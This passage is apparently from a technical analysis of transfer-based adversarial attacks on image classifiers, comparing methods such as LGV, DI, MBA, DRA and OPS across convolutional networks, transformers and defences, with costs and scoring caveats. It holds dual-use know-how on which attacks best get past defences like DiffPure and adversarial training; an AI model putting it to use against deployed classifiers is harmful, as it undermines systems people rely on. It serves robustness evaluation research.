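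| Ghost networks | 43.9 | 39.2 | 66.5 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Skip Gradient Method | 46.5 | 42.1 | 64.9 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| DI | 49.6 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 56.1 | 91.2 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 71.9 | 98.6 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 74.4 | 72.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 74.5 | 93.3 | 79.6 | 59.2 |
| DRA | 86.4 | 85.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 |

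The older methods rank in the same order as in 2022, with LGV first, followed by DI, the Skip Gradient Method and ghost networks. But LGV's average lead over DI is 10.5 points, compared with about 20 in 2022 when both used momentum. The score for ghost networks may be slightly too low. Their published rate on Swin is 9.9%, 18 points below momentum alone, although they beat momentum on the three other transformers.

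The best newer methods score well above both LGV and DI. OPS, which transforms the input, has the highest average, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, is 4.6 points behind. MBA, Adversarial Weight Tuning and L2T, which include methods from both families, are within 3 points of each other.

The spread within each family is much larger than the gap between the two best methods. Input transformations range from 33.9% for translation smoothing to 90.4% for OPS, and retrained surrogates vary almost as much. Retraining doesn't guarantee better transfer than random resizing (DI). The meta-transfer attack, which trains a surrogate so that its adversarial examples fool other ready-made networks, averages 45.2%, about the same as DI. The quantization aware attack, which trains a surrogate to imitate networks with rounded weights and internal values, averages 44.3%.

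For retrained surrogates, the ResNet-50 column partly measures transfer, because the examples are no longer computed on the ordinary ResNet-50. The meta-transfer attack fools the ordinary ResNet-50 only 68.7% of the time. Leaving the column out treats all methods alike, but it also removes some evidence about these surrogates.

Some strong attacks belong to neither family. Maximin expected flatness (MEF) looks for broad peaks by sampling points around the picture, and averages 75.7% on the 12 networks, slightly more than L2T. It computes gradients on an unmodified surrogate using slightly changed pictures, so averaging over inputs can help without recognisable transformations such as resizing or rotation.

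The benchmark also includes one method that combines both families. Learning to Learn Transferable Attack (LLTA) resizes and pads the picture and learns varying decay factors for the surrogate's skip connections. It averages 66.5%, or 33 points above momentum alone. DI and the Skip Gradient Method add 12 and 9 points separately, so LLTA's gain is larger than their sum. Some of that gain may come from learning the factors or from extra gradient evaluations rather than from combining the two families.

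### One surrogate or four?

The benchmark lists LGV, MBA and ghost networks in its table of ensemble attacks. According to the caption, every attack in the table used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. If LGV did use all four, comparing it with DI on ResNet-50 would be unfair, and its success on the other three would not be transfer, because it would have used those models to generate the attack.

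The results suggest that LGV and ghost networks used only ResNet-50. The ordinary attack on all four networks fools Inception-v3 99.5% of the time, while LGV fools it 80.6% of the time and ghost networks 51.6%. The last two rates would be surprisingly low for attacks that had Inception-v3's gradients.

It is harder to tell whether the benchmark used one surrogate or several for MBA, because MBA fools Inception-v3 96.5% of the time. That rate is plausible for one surrogate, since MBA's original experiments reached 73.1% on Inception-v3 with a ResNet-50 surrogate and half the perturbation budget. In the benchmark's targeted test, MBA produces the chosen label on Inception-v3 only 39.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary ensemble, which also suggests a single ResNet-50.

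The transformers and defences are unseen under either reading, and LGV leads DI by an average of 5.2 points on these nine networks. If LGV did have four surrogates, even this small lead would overstate the benefit of exploring the weights.

The ordinary four-network attack has an average success rate of 54.4% on transformers and 50.4% on defences, which is 10 and 6 points higher than LGV. This is probably because networks of different designs vary in ways that 40 versions of ResNet-50 do not. MBA reaches 71.0% and 56.6%. If MBA used one surrogate, varying one well-prepared network can be more useful than adding three ordinary ones.

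Wang and colleagues conclude that ensembles with adaptive weights or other gradient corrections outperform plain averaging, but their table hardly supports this. Of the four such methods they name or test on several networks, only AdaEA beats the plain ensemble's published average, by 0.3 points. SVRE and SMER score slightly below it, and CWA scores 7 points below it.

Results for ensembles also depend on which networks the attacker includes. *TransferBench*, a benchmark of ensemble attacks, criticises earlier evaluations for ignoring this choice and for leaving out robust targets. It also asks whether attacks that query the target a few times need those queries. This last point does not apply to LGV, which makes no queries.

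### Results by target

LGV's average lead over DI hides large differences between targets. The table gives success rates in percent and LGV's lead in percentage points.

| Target | DI | LGV | LGV's lead | DRA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.0 | 97.2 | +26.2 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 66.2 | 95.8 | +29.6 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 57.1 | 80.6 | +23.5 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 27.5 | 28.0 | +0.5 | 75.3 | 90.6 |
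| PiT | 39.7 | 35.8 | −3.9 | 77.7 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 49.5 | 58.8 | +9.3 | 88.7 | 97.1 |
| Swin | 45.3 | 55.9 | +10.6 | 86.4 | 96.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 41.4 | 44.6 | +3.2 | 70.8 | 60.9 |
| Noise remover | 42.0 | 58.2 | +16.2 | 93.2 | 98.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | 28.8 | 32.7 | +3.9 | 85.7 | 69.4 |
| NRP | 58.3 | 67.2 | +8.9 | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| DiffPure | 19.9 | 18.0 | −1.9 | 75.3 | 88.9 |

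On the convolutional networks, LGV leads by 24 to 30 points, much as it did in 2022. On ViT, it leads by five pictures out of 1,000, and on PiT it is behind. It does better on Visformer, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, and on Swin, which processes the picture in small windows. LGV seems to work best when the target processes pictures at least partly as ResNet-50 does.

These results are consistent with the earlier explanation that LGV keeps the attack from fitting one set of weights but not from fitting the ResNet-50 design. They also suggest that adding DI to LGV should help most on ViT and PiT, but the benchmark does not test that combination.

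A different surrogate may help too. Wang and colleagues used ViT instead of ResNet-50 as the surrogate for several attacks designed for transformers. The best, LL2S, randomly leaves out or rearranges parts of the surrogate's attention layers and learns during the attack which changes to use. It averages 84.3% on the four convolutional networks and 85.8% on the three other transformers. Varying the surrogate's internals can therefore work well across architectures, although ghost networks do poorly on ResNet-50. The benchmark doesn't run DI or OPS on ViT, so these results don't show which family works better there.

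LGV's lead on the defences also varies. It is 16 points on the noise remover but only 3 to 4 on the adversarially trained network and randomized smoothing, and DI is slightly ahead on DiffPure. Success on standard networks poorly predicts success on defences. MBA succeeds almost every time on the three convolutional networks but only 24.8% of the time on DiffPure.

DRA slightly beats OPS on average across the five defences, although OPS wins on three of them. DRA leads by 10 points on the adversarially trained network and by 16 on randomized smoothing, while OPS leads by 14 on DiffPure. A test on only one of these defences could therefore put either attack ahead.

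Some of this may be because DRA's gradients resemble those of a robust surrogate, since DRA trains the surrogate's gradient to follow the distribution of real images. The benchmark cannot test this explanation, because none of its tables compares these attacks with one that uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

### Targeted attacks

The benchmark runs its targeted attacks for 300 steps. Its tables for these attacks leave out DI and LGV but include MBA, which can be compared with five input transformations. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the seven unseen standard networks.

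| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| MBA | 82.8 | 53.1 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 23.7 |
| STM | 79.3 | 15.1 |

In the targeted test, L2T does much better than the other five methods. MBA succeeds twice as often as block shuffle and rotation, though the two are nearly level in the untargeted test. OPS drops from first place in the untargeted test to fifth in the targeted one. An untargeted ranking therefore cannot be used in place of a targeted one.

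L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, but it averages higher than the Everywhere attack, which Wang and colleagues call state-of-the-art on nearly all models. They also write that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better. Everywhere divides the picture into small regions and puts them together as the surrogate's input, so that the change covers everything a network may look at. It averages 54.0% on the seven networks, well above most general-purpose transformations but 24 points below L2T. L2T also leads in the published averages, with 56.6% against 41.3% for Everywhere.

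Preparing the surrogate can also help targeted attacks. SASD-WS trains the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimisation, then scales its weights to imitate an average over many smaller networks. It reaches 54.2%, about the same as Everywhere and MBA. Retraining for flatness and covering more of the picture therefore give similar results here.

Most targeted attacks almost never succeed against several of the defences. Every method except OPS succeeds at most 0.3% of the time on the adversarially trained network and at most 0.4% on randomized smoothing. The reported rates for OPS are 45.2% and 36.3%, although it produces the chosen label only 13.0% of the time on an undefended ViT. The five defence figures for OPS look like untargeted rates, which count any wrong label. If so, its published targeted average of 37.7% is too high, so the table above uses only standard networks.

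### What the attacks cost

LGV pays for its extra training once, whereas an attack that averages many transformed copies pays more for every picture.

To compare them, count each training picture as one gradient evaluation, since it also takes one forward and one backward pass. If the extra training runs for $E$ epochs on $D$ pictures, and the other attack averages $m$ copies at each of $K$ steps, the costs are equal when the number of attacked pictures is

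$$N^*=\frac{E\,D}{K\,(m-1)}.$$

LGV's ten extra epochs over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures take about 12.8 million gradient evaluations. Averaging 20 copies at each of ten steps takes 200 gradient evaluations per attacked picture, 190 more than using one copy. LGV therefore needs less compute than averaging copies only when the attacker attacks more than about $12.8\text{ million}/190\approx67{,}000$ pictures.

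The result depends heavily on the attack that LGV replaces:

| Attack without extra training | Gradient evaluations per picture | Pictures at which LGV's cost is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, 5 copies | 50 | 320,000 |
| Ten steps, 10 copies | 100 | 142,000 |
| Ten steps, 20 copies | 200 | 67,000 |
| Ten steps, OPS with 26 evaluations per step | 260 | 51,000 |
| Ten steps, OPS with 901 evaluations per step | 9,010 | 1,400 |
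| 300 steps, 20 copies | 6,000 | 2,200 |

The last row assumes that LGV also runs for 300 steps. Because targeted attacks take so many steps, the compute saved during them offsets the extra training much sooner. Training for five epochs instead of ten halves every number in the last column.

Training takes more computation per picture than an attack step does, because it must compute gradients for the weights as well as for the internal values, while an attack needs only the gradient that leads back to the picture. If a forward pass and each kind of gradient take about the same computation, training takes 1.5 times as much per picture, and the break-even point for 20 copies rises from 67,000 pictures to about 101,000. Methods such as MBA, which compute two gradients for each training update, raise it further.

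Most published tests use far fewer pictures. For the benchmark's 1,000 pictures, LGV's extra training takes as much computation as adding 1,280 copies of each picture at every step. Transformation attacks usually gain little beyond about 20 copies, so LGV needs much more computation than they do in a test of this size, unless someone has already done the training.

#### Success for the computation spent

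The diversity-ensemble, which averages five resized copies, has an average success rate of 65.5% on the 12 networks, 9 points above LGV. It needs no training and, at the benchmark's scale, takes less compute than LGV. LGV is still ahead on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, by 4 and 6.5 points, but on transformers the diversity-ensemble reaches 65.3% and LGV only 44.6%.

The diversity-ensemble takes five gradient evaluations per step, while the ordinary attack on four networks takes four. The two are practically equal on defences, but the diversity-ensemble is 11 points ahead on transformers. Here, varying the image helps more than adding three convolutional networks, for nearly the same computation.

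OPS's lead may require much more computation. OPS beats DeCoWA by almost 15 points on the benchmark's unseen standard networks. In its original paper, the lead was 12 points with the 901-evaluation setting and 2 points with the default. This suggests that the benchmark may have used something close to the larger setting, but it is only weak evidence because the surrogates differ. If it did, attacking the benchmark's 1,000 pictures took about nine million gradient evaluations, compared with 12.8 million for ten epochs of ordinary training.

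After fine-tuning, DRA needs only one evaluation per step. An evaluator who attacks many images, or reuses the surrogate for many targets, may therefore prefer DRA to OPS even though DRA's average is lower. The total compute depends on how long the fine-tuning runs, and each fine-tuning update takes more compute than an ordinary one.

LGV might do better with more steps, since a ten-step attack would normally use at most ten of its 40 weight sets. Running LGV for 40 steps would still take less computation per picture than using five copies over ten steps, but the benchmark doesn't include such a run.

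Equal numbers of gradient evaluations can also take different amounts of time. An attacker can process 20 transformed copies together, because none depends on the others. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* instead draws $N$ points around the picture at each step and uses each point's gradient to choose the direction of the next. Over $K$ steps, the attacker has to run $K\times N$ evaluations in sequence for each picture. The method is a better use of samples only if choosing directions this way improves the attack enough to justify the extra time.

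#### Access to training data

DI, L2T and OPS need only a trained network. LGV, MBA and DRA also need training images, which most evaluators of ImageNet classifiers have, but an evaluator of a commercial classifier with secret training data may not. Downloading an LGV or DRA surrogate avoids the need for both training and data, if the surrogate performs the same task as the target.

A weight-space method can perform well without training data. Adversarial Weight Tuning uses none to adjust the surrogate, and it averages 72.4%, half a point above MBA and 16 points above LGV.

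### Software and scoring

The same attack can score quite differently in two studies. Momentum on a standard ResNet-50 fools ViT 14.5% of the time in the 2026 benchmark, while *The Scissors Effect* reports 34.9% for a ViT with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. The differences on Inception-v3 and Swin are smaller, at 14 and 13 points, but still about as large as many of the gains claimed for new attacks.

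DI's gain is more stable than the scores themselves:

| Target | 2026 benchmark: momentum | With DI | Gain | *The Scissors Effect*: momentum | With DI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 57.1 | +19.7 | 51.9 | 66.5 | +14.6 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 27.5 | +13.0 | 34.9 | 49.2 | +14.3 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 45.3 | +17.2 | 40.9 | 54.1 | +13.2 |

The studies used different images, different step sizes and possibly different versions of the target networks, yet their average gains were similar, at 16.6 and 14.0 points. This is a good reason to judge a technique by how much it improves the score within one experiment, rather than by comparing its score with another technique's score from a different paper.

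#### Pictures that the target already gets wrong

Some of the gap between studies probably comes from pictures that the target mislabels before any attack. Suppose that this is a share $b$ of the pictures, and that they all stay mislabelled. If the attack fools a share $s$ of the rest, its success rate over all pictures is

$$b+(1-b)s.$$

Counting every picture raises both scores in a comparison but multiplies the difference between them by $1-b$, where $b$ is the share of pictures that the target mislabels without an attack. In *The Scissors Effect*, counting only the pictures that the target labels correctly makes DI's gains and losses roughly a fifth larger. This implies that the targets mislabelled roughly 15% to 19% of the pictures without an attack.

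If ViT is typical, removing those pictures would reduce momentum's 34.9% to between 20% and 23%, closing more than half of the gap to the benchmark's 14.5%. That 14.5% can include few free successes, because plain I-FGSM scores only 7.5% on the same network.

Free successes matter more for some defences than for others. Among the benchmark's untargeted attacks, the lowest success rate on the adversarially trained network is 38.4%. If this network mislabels 38% of the clean pictures, DI's published rate of 41.4% means that it fools about 5% of the remaining pictures, and LGV's 44.6% means that it fools about 11%. Under this assumption, LGV's adjusted rate is about twice DI's, although their published rates are nearly equal. DRA's adjusted rate is 53% and OPS's is 37%, so DRA's lead grows from 10 points to 16.

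A stricter rule counts only pictures that both the surrogate and the target label correctly. This suits questions about gradients, since a picture the surrogate already mislabels gives little information about how to move away from the correct label. For a claim about a deployed classifier, the choice of rule depends on whether the reader wants its total error under attack or only the errors the attack causes.

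#### Weights, defaults and saved files

The name "ResNet-50" can refer to surrogates with different weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a library of ready-made vision models, noting that they come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Using them may make the targets harder to fool, but it could also change which surrogates work well, since augmentations such as mixup and CutMix made surrogates worse in earlier experiments. Results for a new attack tested with the new weights are not comparable with baseline results copied from a paper that used the old ones.

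Default settings can change an attack too. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, keeps LGV's original training settings but by default runs I-FGSM without momentum. The 2026 benchmark normally uses momentum, which helps LGV under this kind of budget. According to the Torchattacks documentation, the batch size during the extra training may also affect success, and the original value was 256.

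Another difference arises when researchers save the adversarial examples. During an attack, a pixel value can be a fraction such as 106.4, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so saving it as a PNG rounds it to 106. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is about 3% of a budget of 16 levels but 12.5% of a budget of four. JPEG compression also discards fine detail and may weaken an attack further. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the saved files because a real attacker would usually have to submit one.

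#### How certain are small leads?

The benchmark gives one rate per attack and target, without a confidence interval. With 1,000 pictures, a rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. Comparing two attacks on the same pictures can reduce this uncertainty, but only if the researchers record which pictures each attack succeeded on. LGV's half-point lead on ViT is far too small to interpret, and even its 4-point deficit on PiT is uncertain without those records.

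In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen measured this uncertainty by resampling the pictures, because repeating an attack with new random transformations leaves the pictures the same. DI's loss from the robust surrogate to Inception-v3 was 6.1 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 8.1. For a claim about targets in general, they resampled the four targets. The average loss was 12.1 points, with a much wider interval from 7.2 to 16.9.

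The choice of targets matters at least as much when comparing LGV with DI. LGV's lead over DI ranges from −3.9 to +29.6 points across the benchmark's 12 targets, with a standard deviation of 11. Its average lead would be 26 points if the benchmark had only convolutional targets and 4 points if it had only the four transformers.
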